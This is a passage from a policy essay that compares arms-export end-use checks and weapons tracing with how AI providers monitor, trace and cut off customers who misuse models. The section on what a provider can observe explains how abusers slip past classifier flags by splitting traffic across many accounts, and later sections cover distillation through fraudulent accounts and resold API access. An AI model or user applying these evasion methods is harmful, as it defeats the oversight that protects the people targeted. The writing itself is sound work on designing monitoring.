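Switzerland sends inspectors abroad for the narrower purpose of checking that buyers have not passed Swiss weapons on. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) made such checks in six countries in 2024: Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. Jordan failed one in February 2025. According to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*, it did not let the inspectors see certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of some others. A refusal like this is still useful evidence of how seriously the buyer takes its promise.

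Switzerland has since reduced the number of promises it asks for. Global Sanctions' *Switzerland extends export control exemptions for trade in military equipment* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 Switzerland extended exemptions from some non-re-export declarations to all members of the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Inspectors have no promise to check when an export is exempt, and three of the six countries that SECO visited in 2024 are EU members.

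### What an AI provider can observe

Unlike arms inspectors, a provider that hosts its model can record how customers use what it supplied. For each request, it can log the account, the time, the customer's text or audio, and the model's answer. No provider could employ enough people to read all of this, so monitoring usually combines automated and human checks.

Automated classifiers, which are often smaller AI models, score requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. They can block a request or flag it for later review. The provider then looks for patterns across the account, such as repeated flags, a sudden rise in volume or payment details shared with a banned customer. Human reviewers examine the most worrying accounts. Some providers publish threat reports describing the misuse they found so that other companies can look for the same methods. OpenAI, for example, has published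 reports on its bans of users linked to China.

Account-level patterns matter because reviewing every flagged request can take a lot of labor. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business accounts that each send 1,000 requests a day, and its classifier flags one innocent request in every 1,000. The classifier will produce 10,000 false flags a day. If each takes five minutes to review, the provider will need about 100 full-time reviewers to read them all.

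Now suppose one customer uses the model to track dissidents, and the classifier flags one in 50 of that customer's requests. This account will collect about 20 flags a day, while a typical account collects one. If reviewers open only accounts with at least ten flags in a day, they will find this customer on more than 99% of days. If the false flags were spread randomly, they would open an innocent account only about once every two and a half years.

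In practice, false flags cluster among customers with legitimate reasons to ask about the same subjects as wrongdoers. A newspaper analysing leaked police files, or a charity that documents torture, will send requests about the same subjects as a secret police force. If 50 of the accounts belong to such organisations and attract flags at the same rate as the wrongdoer, about 51 accounts will pass the threshold and only one will be misusing the model. The classifier has identified the subject matter correctly, but reviewers still have to find out who is using each account and what they are doing.

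A customer who is misusing a model can avoid standing out by, for example, splitting 1,000 daily requests among 20 accounts. Each account then sends 50 requests a day and gets about one flag, the same as an ordinary customer. To detect this, the provider has to link the accounts through payments, sign-in patterns or similar requests, which is harder if the accounts were bought through several resellers.

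The number of accounts a provider bans is a poor measure of how well it monitors, because the number can rise when its classifier improves, when misuse increases or when one spammer keeps opening new accounts. The number is more informative if the provider also publishes how many bans it reversed on appeal, how many began with an outside tip and how much of its traffic it monitored. Threat reports cover only cases that the provider detected and chose to publish, so they show what its methods can catch but not how much they miss.

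### What the provider cannot see

Customers often have good reasons to keep their requests private. Hospitals must protect patients' records, and law firms must keep clients' secrets. Some business contracts include "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store requests after answering them. A classifier can still score each request as it passes through, but if a journalist reports misuse three months later, the provider will have no stored requests to review.

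The provider can compromise between storing everything and storing nothing. It could keep only the classifier's scores and the daily volume, which would reveal a sudden change without exposing the content. It could also keep encrypted requests for a short period and require two senior employees to approve opening them after a serious alert. Either arrangement has to be in the contract from the beginning.

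When a cloud partner runs the model, the developer may receive only usage totals. The partner has the details but knows less about how people misuse that model. The two can agree that the partner will run the developer's classifiers and report serious alerts, with the customer's identity if necessary. Without such an agreement, each might reasonably assume that the other is monitoring. In a closed network, such as a military's classified system, neither will see anything unless the customer gives them the logs.

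### Requests and purposes

Even a complete log may not show why someone sent a request. A detective looking for a fraudster's accomplices and an intelligence officer looking for a journalist's sources could both upload phone records and ask which ten people had the most calls with a particular number.

The interior ministry in the invented case poses the same problem. Emergency calls are full of names, addresses and threats, so a classifier that detected these might flag the ministry's permitted calls more often than its tapped ones. A better classifier could flag recordings in which no emergency operator speaks. But some of those might be legitimate, such as a call between an ambulance crew and a hospital, and the provider would need the phone company's records to tell which were.

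Users sometimes reveal their purpose, as the user linked to Chinese law enforcement did in the status reports. A business customer may also reveal it in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user's request. If the ministry's instructions told the model to sort intercepted calls by speaker, the provider would not need to guess the purpose. But a customer that knew the provider read system prompts could easily write more neutral ones.

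The provider can ask the customer to state the purpose of each request, or at least of each project. A dishonest customer will lie, but the lie will be a specific statement that someone can check, like the false declarations in the Heckler & Koch case.

To check such a statement, someone needs to know which employee sent the request, what case they were working on, what legal authority they had and what they did with the answer. The deployer has this information, and the provider can ask for it but usually cannot collect it independently.

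### How little companies report

If deployers have the missing information, the simplest solution is to ask them to report misuse. Evidence from company filings suggests that few AI companies will do this unless required to. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses three public databases to identify 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems caused harm. It compares these with the risks that companies described in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

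The researchers sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether the company had mentioned the relevant type. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not mentioned it before the incident or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The results were worst for social harms. In the disinformation and surveillance category, the companies had never mentioned the risk in 62 of 64 incidents.

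Companies had mentioned the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in only 24% where they had deployed someone else's. This is worrying for any arrangement that relies on deployers to volunteer what they know. However, the gap could be partly innocent, since a deployer may cover AI under a general warning about defective products.

The study has several limitations. Companies write these filings for investors and only have to include risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so an omission does not mean that a company broke the law. The company may also have told a regulator or its customers privately. The incidents include malfunctions as well as misuse. Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the matched sample, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. AI models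 did most of the classification, but their results closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

Some of these limitations probably make the results look better than they should. The databases rely on media coverage, so they leave out undiscovered misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues also counted a risk as disclosed if a company mentioned the general type in its filing, even if it didn't mention the product involved. Still, disclosure has improved, and the share of incidents whose risk type a company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

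Arms buyers report some problems themselves. The Pentagon's list of possible violations includes 15 incidents that recipients reported, but according to GAO these concerned lost items, storage problems and modifications. Reporting such problems doesn't require a government to admit that it used a weapon for a forbidden purpose. Ukraine also had good reason to help the Pentagon keep track of missiles, because it did not want Russia to capture them. Similarly, an AI deployer has good reason to report stolen passwords, because it is a victim of the theft, but much less reason to report that its own managers ordered illegal surveillance.

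### Dividing the checks

Each party can make the checks it has the information for, and an outsider can compare the results. The table shows how this division could work for a deployer whose misuse could do serious harm, such as a police force or an intelligence agency.

| What to check | What the provider logs | What the deployer records | What an outside auditor compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the model | Account, time and place of sign-in | The employee behind each account, and their job | Sign-ins with staff records |
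| What they asked for | Requests and answers, or only classifier scores if the contract protects content | A case number and purpose for each request | A random sample of requests with the case files |
| Whether they had authority | Usually nothing | The warrant, consent or other permission | The date and scope of the permission with the request |
| What happened afterwards | Usually nothing | Decisions based on the answer, and any complaints | Complaints and court cases with both sets of records |
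| Whether anything is missing from the records | Every account and installed copy it has supplied | Every unit and product that uses the model | Both lists with invoices and the deployer's own computer systems |

The deployer should have a fixed deadline for reporting events such as a stolen account, a use outside the approved purpose or a serious complaint. The provider should tell the deployer about alerts that suggest a rogue employee. If the evidence suggests that the deployer's managers are responsible, the provider should send it to the auditor first, because warning the managers would give them time to alter the case files.

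The auditor needs to sample in both directions, from the provider's log to the case files to find requests that had no approved purpose, and from complaints, arrests or court cases back to the log to find uses that were never logged. The last row of the table addresses the mistake in El Salvador, where staff could have counted perfectly every year and still missed the 268 items they had wrongly treated as exempt.

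An auditor can also reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by reading the case files under a duty of confidentiality and telling the provider only whether the requests complied with the contract. The provider does not need to know the name of a suspect or a patient to decide whether to continue the service.

Intelligence agencies will object that an outsider cannot see their files without a security clearance. The government that grants the clearance may be the one whose conduct is in question, so it could choose a sympathetic auditor. A judge or a parliamentary oversight body with its own legal powers would be more independent, where one exists. If the agency refuses every credible auditor, the provider should treat the refusal as a failed check, as SECO did with Jordan's refusal.

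Closed networks need one more safeguard, because the deployer holds the provider's share of the records as well as its own. Each day, the software can produce a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from that day's log and the previous day's code. The deployer sends only the code to the auditor. The code reveals nothing about the requests, but if someone later deletes or alters an entry, the log will no longer produce the same code. When visiting the site, the auditor can use the codes to check that the log is intact before comparing it with the case files. The method protects only what the software recorded, so it would not detect requests that the deployer sent to a second, unregistered copy of the model.

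## Tracing capability that passes to someone else

An audit can show how a customer used a model, but not what happened after the customer passed access to someone else. Arms suppliers have the same problem when a weapon is found with a group they never sold to. Investigators then work backwards from the weapon to the last party known to have held it lawfully. An AI provider can sometimes trace an account this way, but a copied model is much harder to trace.

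### How weapons leave lawful hands

Conflict Armament Research's *Diversion Digest* (2018) covers 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries affected by conflict. The organisation counts as diversion any loss of weapons from state control that leaves them with unauthorised users. This can happen through a false end user, resale by a genuine end user, theft or capture in battle.

A false end user gets an export licence with forged or misleading papers. In 2006, United Nations experts monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained an end-user certificate, supposedly from Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. Domit and colleagues report that the certificate had the same reference number as a genuine one issued that day. The broker's stated director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. Burkina Faso confirmed that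 the certificate was false, but the experts never identified the real buyer.

A genuine buyer may also break its promise and pass the weapons on. In 2015, Czechia exported seven attack helicopters to the United Arab Emirates under a licence that forbade retransfer. UN experts later obtained a contract for the Libyan National Army, a party to Libya's civil war, to acquire 11 helicopters of that type. Seven of their serial numbers matched those of the helicopters Czechia had exported.

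In theft and capture, unlike resale, the lawful holder loses the weapon against its will, though it may still be at fault if it guarded the weapon badly. Organised traffickers can combine several methods. IANSA (2022), a campaign network against small arms, lists front companies, illicit brokers and smuggling among them.

### From a serial number to the last lawful holder

Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) is the result of three years of tracing in Iraq and Syria. Its teams examined 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition that local forces had recovered from the group. A trace normally goes like this:

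1. Investigators photograph the item, record where they saw it and ask its new holders when and where they seized it.
2. They read the marks. A serial number identifies one weapon, while a lot number identifies a production batch that may contain thousands of rockets.
3. They ask the manufacturer or its government to look up the number and tell them who bought the item, when, and with what promises about re-export.
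4. They ask that buyer where the item went next, and continue along the chain until someone cannot or will not answer.

The last lawful holder on record may not be the one who diverted the weapon. Of the 67 replies that governments sent about items found in Iraq and Syria, 42 showed an original sale to the Iraqi government. Islamic State presumably captured most of these items in battle. If Iraqi officers had sold them instead, the export records would look the same, so investigators need other evidence to tell whether a buyer was robbed or dishonest.

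Missing records or markings can also stop a trace. Belgium traced a rifle found in the Syrian city of Kobane to a 1979 order for Pakistan, which confirmed receiving it but could not say what happened next. Small-calibre cartridges made up almost 93% of the ammunition, and they rarely have lot numbers once removed from their boxes.

Attempts to hide a weapon's origin can themselves leave evidence. Someone had milled the serial numbers off two Chinese rifles found in Kobane, Syria, and painted over the damage in black. Investigators had seen hundreds of rifles altered the same way in South Sudan, where Sudan's intelligence service had supplied them to armed groups. The match suggested a shared source, but it did not show whether China, Sudan or an intermediary had sent the two rifles to Syria.

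### Weapons bought by governments and used by Islamic State

On 12 December 2015, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile tube to the US Army through an American dealer, Kiesler Police Supply. The army had signed a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Iraqi police recovered the tube from Islamic State in Ramadi on 9 February 2016, 59 days after it left Bulgaria.

Conflict Armament Research could not document every step in between. But a Syrian opposition group later published photographs of its fighters using a missile from the same lot. That missile's serial number was 365, and the one from Ramadi was number 286. This suggests that the United States had sent the batch to Syrian rebels, but it doesn't show how the Ramadi missile reached Islamic State.

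The evidence for a batch of Romanian rockets is more complete. Romania delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army in December 2014, after the army had promised not to re-export them. In July 2016, Islamic State published a video of equipment it had captured from the New Syrian Army, a group the United States had armed and trained. A crate in the video had the same lot number as the Romanian rockets. Investigators also found rockets from that lot among items Iraqi forces had recovered near Fallujah, in Tal Afar and in Mosul.

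Saudi Arabia broke a similar promise. Its defence ministry had told Bulgaria that a consignment of rockets was for Saudi land forces, who would not transfer it without Bulgaria's written permission. Iraqi forces later recovered rockets from the consignment in Ramadi, Fallujah and Mosul.

Conflict Armament Research concluded that both governments had passed weapons on without permission, apparently to Syrian opposition forces. Islamic State then obtained them in several ways, including capture and mergers between armed groups. The organisation called such retransfers a significant source of Islamic State's weapons, but it traced only the items it considered most important, so its results cannot show what share of the arsenal came this way.

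When the organisation published its report, neither government had answered its questions about the traced weapons. The report records no penalty for either government. The supplier states agreed that the United States had diverted weapons it had promised not to re-export. EU rules require member states to consider a buyer's record of keeping such promises before they approve more exports, but that is a much weaker consequence than a fine. The import certificates for some other shipments to the United States contained no such promise, so it was free to re-export those weapons.

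The organisation found that the manufacturers and their governments had acted lawfully. Belgian police used some of its data in criminal investigations, but those investigations concerned parts for homemade bombs.

### Pistols shipped through the United States to Colombia

The German gun maker SIG Sauer exported about 47,000 pistols to its American sister company between 2009 and 2011. NHPR, a New Hampshire radio station, notes that both companies had the same German owner. More than 38,000 of the pistols went on to Colombia, where the national police received them under a contract with the US military. According to DW's *Sig Sauer execs strike court deal over illegal sales* (2019), the company's German export licence banned sales to Colombia because of the civil war there.

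*Case 04* (Grässlin and Rohde, 2020) gives a chronology of the investigation. Grässlin, a campaigner, filed a criminal complaint against the managers in 2014. Investigators had to trace each pistol individually, and German customs officers worked with agencies in Colombia and the United States to identify shipments sent under a false destination.

Prosecutors charged five managers in April 2018, as DW's *Sig Sauer accused of illegal gun shipments* (2018) reports. A year later, a court in Kiel convicted three of them after they confessed as part of a deal:

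| Person or company | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Chief executive of the American company | 18 months, suspended, and €600,000 |
| Manager in Germany | 10 months, suspended, and €600,000 |
| Former executive in Germany | 10 months, suspended, and €60,000 |
| SIG Sauer | Confiscation of more than €11 million |

The company appealed the confiscation, but the Federal Court of Justice upheld it in July 2021, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2021). The ruling allowed the state to take the full revenue from the sales from both the German seller and the American intermediary. A supplier therefore could not keep the proceeds by routing the sale through a related company.

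The American chief executive's lawyer said his client had known the pistols were going to Colombia but had thought this was legal because the US and Colombian governments had agreed the sale. Because the case ended in a deal, this defence went largely untested. Spartanat (2019), a military equipment site, quoted the presiding judge as saying the defendants could have been acquitted in a contested trial.

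The court tried only company managers, not the US military, which had ordered the pistols, or the Colombian police, who received them. A dossier by the children's charity terre des hommes describes SIG Sauer pistols reaching paramilitaries, guerrillas and drug cartels in Colombia, partly through criminals in the police. But Colombia had bought about 125,000 of the company's pistols from the United States, and the German factory had made only some of them, probably more than 30,000. A pistol found with a cartel may therefore not have been one of those exported illegally.

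In both cases the US military bought European weapons for someone else to use. German prosecutors could punish SIG Sauer's managers because the law held the exporter responsible for a false destination, while Bulgaria and Romania had only a written promise from a powerful ally.

### The same routes for AI

If an AI provider has kept its logs, it can trace a request to a model it hosts back to an account, then to a payment and a registered customer. This is often easier than tracing a rifle, but the customer may know nothing about the misuse.

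| Route | Closest arms equivalent | What could link the misuse to the first customer | Whether the provider can still withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resold account | Resale by a genuine buyer | Logs, payments and signs of many unrelated users | Yes, but the reseller may have other accounts |
| Stolen credentials | Theft | Sign-ins that do not fit the customer's records | Yes, by cancelling the credentials |
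| Front company | False end user | Owners, staff or payments shared with the hidden user | Yes, once the provider identifies it |
| Distillation | Copying a weapon's design | Request patterns across linked accounts | It can stop further copying, but not the new model |
| Modified open weights | Reactivating a disabled weapon | Usually nothing, because nobody had to register | No |

**Resold accounts.** Resold access is already part of a wider rise in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. The agency also said the attackers were exploiting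 familiar weaknesses, so better access control would be only part of the solution.

A customer who resells an account without permission should be held responsible for doing so, even if they know nothing about the buyer's plans, because the resale prevents the provider from vetting the buyer. A professional reseller bears more responsibility, since it chooses the buyers and may hold the only records of who they are. The final user remains responsible for any attack they carry out. The provider bears more responsibility if it ignores clear signs of resale, such as hundreds of unrelated people using one small firm's account.

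An authorised reseller should be able to identify its customers when the provider reports serious misuse. Hidden intermediaries are a known risk in arms exports. In one case described by Domit and colleagues, a European state licensed an ammunition export on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out, and the ammunition later turned up with an armed group in Sudan.

**Stolen credentials.** A customer whose credentials are stolen is a victim, as the Iraqi army was when it lost weapons in battle. The customer may share responsibility for the misuse if it stored the credentials carelessly or waited to report the theft. Once the customer reports the theft, the provider can stop the misuse, so any further delay is the provider's fault.

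A customer that resold its access may falsely claim the access was stolen. Billing records can help distinguish theft from resale, because a victim of theft would normally dispute a sudden rise in charges, while a reseller would have a reason to pay them.

**Front companies.** A front company and the user behind it should share responsibility, because the company exists to hide that user. The provider's responsibility depends largely on whether its identity checks at sign-up were adequate. Openly owned subsidiaries are different because they don't hide their parent companies. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to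 China's military.

According to the Atlantic Council, these sales were legal because US export law on AI did not extend a parent company's restrictions to its subsidiaries. OpenAI said it allowed some Chinese-owned customers where it could enforce its protections, and Google said its policies in Singapore banned distillation. A provider that knowingly accepts such a customer cannot later claim it was deceived about who owned the customer, though it may have been deceived about how the customer would use the model.

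In **distillation**, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a June 2026 letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. The accounts had exchanged nearly 29 million messages with Anthropic's model, Claude. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over similar suspicions the same month.

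By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges. In the earlier monitoring example, an ordinary business account sent 1,000 requests in a single day, so an average account in this campaign might not have stood out. A provider would have had to link the accounts to see the scale of the copying.

Even good logs show only that someone collected the model's answers. To prove distillation, the provider also has to show that someone used them to train another model. Similar behaviour in the two models is weak evidence, because both developers may have trained on the same public text.

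A developer that distils a model chooses the new model's training data, safeguards and customers, so it should be responsible for the new model as its provider. The original provider is responsible for making reasonable efforts to detect the copying while it can still close the accounts used for it, but it does not control what the new model's customers do.

**Copies in closed networks.** A provider that installs its model on customers' own servers could make a small, distinctive change to each copy. If a copy leaked, the change would identify the customer it came from, like a serial number. Retraining the leaked copy might erase this mark. Even an intact mark would not show whether the customer had sold the copy or a thief had taken it.

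### Open weights and the missing end user

When a publisher releases a model's weights for anonymous download, nobody has the reliable knowledge of end use that EU governments need before they approve an arms export. If the publisher discovers a month later that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks, it can warn the public and take down its own download page, but existing copies will keep working.

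The benefits of openness make the comparison less persuasive. Researchers can study the model itself instead of relying on its developer's account. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Users also don't depend on continued permission from a supplier or its government. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic briefly suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a directive from the US Commerce Department. A government could not have switched off downloaded copies in the same way.

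The deployer of a downloaded model also has full control over it, including its instructions, its safeguards, who can use it and whether to keep logs. This is a strong reason to hold the deployer responsible for misuse, but it does little to excuse a publisher who released the model recklessly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) question whether keeping weights private does much to prevent military misuse. They argue that attackers can extract information from closed models through their answers, and that armed forces can adapt both open and closed commercial models. The accusations against Alibaba support part of this argument. But if Anthropic's account is right, the copying required thousands of accounts, which a provider had some chance of finding and closing. Downloading published weights doesn't require such a network of accounts. Keeping weights private therefore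 makes copying slower and easier to detect, even if it doesn't prevent it.

The fairest division holds the publisher responsible for releasing the model and the deployer responsible for how it uses the model. Before release, the publisher should test what the model can do, including after someone has removed its safeguards. It should also consider how much the release would add to what people can already do with other models, and whether hosted access would provide most of the benefits with less risk. A publisher that does this carefully should not have to answer for every later crime, but one that knows its model gives serious help with making a biological weapon cannot defend the release by saying it did not know who would download it.

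Someone who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it makes a separate decision and is responsible for it. A close parallel is the reactivation of decommissioned weapons, which IANSA lists as a method of organised diversion. The person who modifies the model knows which protection they have removed, and the law may treat them as the provider of the modified version. But if they publish it anonymously, victims may have nobody to pursue except the final user.

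### What export controls cover

Export controls apply to some AI models, but they were mostly written for other goods. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that governments can control a model as software or as technology. Software is generally covered if a control list names it or if it was specially designed or modified for a listed item, such as a weapon. Technology is covered if a listed item needs it to reach the controlled level of performance. A model built to guide a particular missile could meet these tests, but a general-purpose model usually would not, even if an army later used it in a weapons system.

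The catch-all rules can cover unlisted models intended for use in weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The rules SIPRI describes would not cover the interior ministry's surveillance of journalists. SIPRI suggests that states could extend their controls to high-risk users who might commit grave human rights violations.

Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt from export controls. A company might therefore need a licence to send a specialised model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone. The US rule of January 2025 would have controlled some unpublished weights, but the Commerce Department has said it will not enforce the rule.

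A hosted model's answers may also be controlled exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data for at least one category of weapon when asked straightforward questions. The tests did not include building the weapons to check whether the information was correct.

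Just Security argues that the company that develops a closed model and gives users access to it is the exporter of such answers. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if it did not know what the user intended, and even if the user had tricked the model. Most theories of complicity would give a supplier much less responsibility. The article notes that the responsible US agencies had not issued authoritative guidance on the question, and it does not extend its argument to open weights.

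Enforcement is difficult even where the rules are clear. A customs officer can open a crate of pistols, but exporters send models and data electronically, often without an official seeing the transfer. SIPRI says authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics, which work best when the exporter has kept records of who received the model.

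## Investigating a breach and cutting off a customer

When a supplier suspects that a customer has broken its conditions, it has to find out what happened and decide whether to keep supplying. The State Department does this for American government arms sales. In an audit published in September 2025, GAO found that most suspected violations had no recorded outcome. Some technology companies have acted more decisively, though usually only after outsiders published evidence.

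### What GAO found

GAO conducted its audit from June 2024 to August 2025 and looked at incidents from January 2019 onwards. It relied mainly on a tracker that the Defense Security Cooperation Agency keeps and shares with the State Department. It also studied 12 incidents, each in a different country, which it picked to illustrate different kinds of violation and outcome, so they may not be typical. GAO interviewed American military staff at 10 embassies and visited five countries.

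In February 2025 the tracker listed 158 suspected violations. The table shows what the State Department had recorded about them.

| State Department's record | Closed | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear finding | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Some information, but no clear finding | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No information on status or findings | 43 | 33 | 76 |
| Total | 105 | 53 | 158 |

Only 30% of the closed cases had a clear finding. Of the open cases, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. Officials may have settled some cases without updating the tracker, as they did with two confirmed violations. But when GAO asked for documents on the 12 sampled incidents, they could produce findings for only two, including the aircraft case that depended on a vague sale agreement.

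Officials had neglected some serious cases. In April 2022, the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. In another case, the official responsible did not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle. That case was still open five years later.

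While the 12 sampled incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. For 10 of the 12 countries, the officials approving the sales had no documented finding to consider. Some of the incidents may have been minor, so the sales weren't necessarily wrong.

The State Department has told Congress about three violations since 2019. One was a security violation, which it described in an informal briefing. The other two involved a hostile armed group in one country using American-supplied vehicles, and the department took 30 weeks to assess and report the second. The law requires a report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials told GAO that they usually wait until they have confirmed one, so Congress may never hear about a possible violation if nobody finishes investigating it.

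The department can act when it finds a breach. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars. The audit covered only transfers between governments, but a campaigner pointed out in The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress* that most American arms exports are commercial sales.

### Why investigations stalled

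GAO found that the problem arose largely because the State Department had never defined which incidents embassy staff should report. Under a Pentagon manual, they were supposed to report every potential violation immediately, but State Department officials didn't want to hear about all of them and disagreed about which ones mattered. One wanted to know about any breach of the storage rules for sensitive weapons, while another thought embassy staff could deal with a hole in a fence themselves. At least 17 incidents reached the State Department more than a month after they reached the Pentagon agency.

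The department also had no required steps or deadlines for an investigation, so officials designed a new approach each time. It had not formally assigned the work to anyone either. One office had been investigating since about 2019, but in 2024 the department's manual still made a different office responsible for reporting violations to Congress. The department later deleted that passage without naming a replacement.

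Some staff may also have feared damaging relations with the buyer. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for this reason. One person's remark is weaker evidence than the missing rules, but embassy staff do have this incentive, because they also manage arms transfers and deal with the buyer's officials every day.

Poor communication made things worse. Staff at one embassy never heard the results of the cases they had reported, so they assumed the State Department had found no violations.

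The department could have written better rules, since in 2023 it had introduced a three-stage process, with assigned responsibilities, for handling reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. It agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations on end-use violations, but GAO still lists them all as open.

### Three companies that cut off a government

Microsoft, Cellebrite and Paragon each withdrew technology from a government customer in 2025. Cellebrite sells tools that extract data from locked phones, and Paragon sells spyware called Graphite. In all three cases, someone other than the supplier made the misuse public.

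| Supplier and customer | Who exposed the suspected misuse | Time from publication to cut-off | What the supplier cut | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry | Journalists | 50 days | Specified cloud storage and AI subscriptions | Other software, cloud and AI services, and cybersecurity work |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty International | 71 days | Use of its products by "the relevant customers" | Unclear, because the company did not name those customers |
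| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp | About a week, according to The Guardian | Its Italian contracts | Nothing in Italy, by the company's account |

Microsoft announced its formal review nine days after The Guardian's report. It later gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. By then the military had probably moved the recordings. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data. Disabling the services may therefore have done little to stop the surveillance.

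The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites reports in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. The ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

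Microsoft finished its review in June 2026. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company is tightening its checks before national security contracts, among other changes. It has also given employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. In May, digital rights groups including EFF had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend more of its business with the military. The dispute continues in Europe. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups filed a complaint in December, based on a whistleblower's evidence about an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

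On 16 December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used **Cellebrite** tools on the phones of a journalist and activists, in some cases to help install spyware. Cellebrite responded on 25 February 2025 by announcing that it had stopped the relevant customers from using its products. Three days later, Amnesty reported that Serbian police had used a Cellebrite tool to unlock a student activist's phone on 25 December, nine days after the first report. Temporarily restricting the customers' access during the investigation might have prevented this.

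**Paragon** moved faster, but the facts are still disputed. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists. The Guardian reported within a week that Paragon had ended its Italian contracts. The Italian government said later in February that the contracts were still in force, and a parliamentary oversight committee reported in June that the intelligence agencies had paused and then ended their use of the spyware.

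The committee found that the agencies had lawfully monitored several migrant-rescue activists, but it found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Francesco Cancellato, a journalist whom WhatsApp had warned. Paragon replied that it had offered to help check whether anyone had used its system against him, and that it ended the contracts because Italy declined. Later that month, the research group Citizen Lab confirmed that the spyware had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues, but it did not establish who was responsible.

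Other suppliers can use Paragon's reason for leaving. If the contract allows it, a company can end the contract because the customer refuses a reasonable check, even if the company cannot prove misuse.

### When one recipient shares a supply with others

Suppliers can cut off one customer without affecting others only if they can separate that customer's supply from everyone else's. Britain could not do this with Israel's supply of F-35 fighter jet parts, because companies in several countries make the parts and many go into a common pool that serves every country flying the jet.

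In September 2024, the British government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel after concluding there was a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of humanitarian law. The suspension covered F-35 parts going directly to Israel but exempted those going into the shared pool. Ministers argued that they could not keep pooled parts from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme and endangering the security of Britain's allies.

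Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, and the High Court dismissed its case on 30 June 2025. The judges saw the question as whether Britain should leave a defence programme that ministers considered vital. They called this an "acutely sensitive and political issue" and left it to the government, which answers to Parliament and voters. They did not decide that Israel was using the jets lawfully. The exemption therefore continued to let British parts reach a user whose conduct had led Britain to suspend other exports.

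An AI provider would face the same problem if a software company served 300 police forces through a single account and one force used the model to track political opponents. The provider could either let the tracking continue or close the account, which would also cut off the other 299 forces. It would probably be reluctant to close the account, so the software company would have a strong bargaining position.

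The provider can avoid this choice more easily than Britain could. It can require the software company to attach a code identifying the police force to each request, so that either company can block one force without affecting the others. The contract has to include this requirement from the start, because a company under investigation has little reason to redesign its product quickly. If a software company refuses to separate its customers, the provider should treat the whole account as one customer and accept that it may have to close the account.

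### Steps for an AI provider

A provider needs a procedure before its first serious case, and a named person in charge of it who earns nothing from the customer's contract. The deadlines below are suggestions for a high-risk customer.

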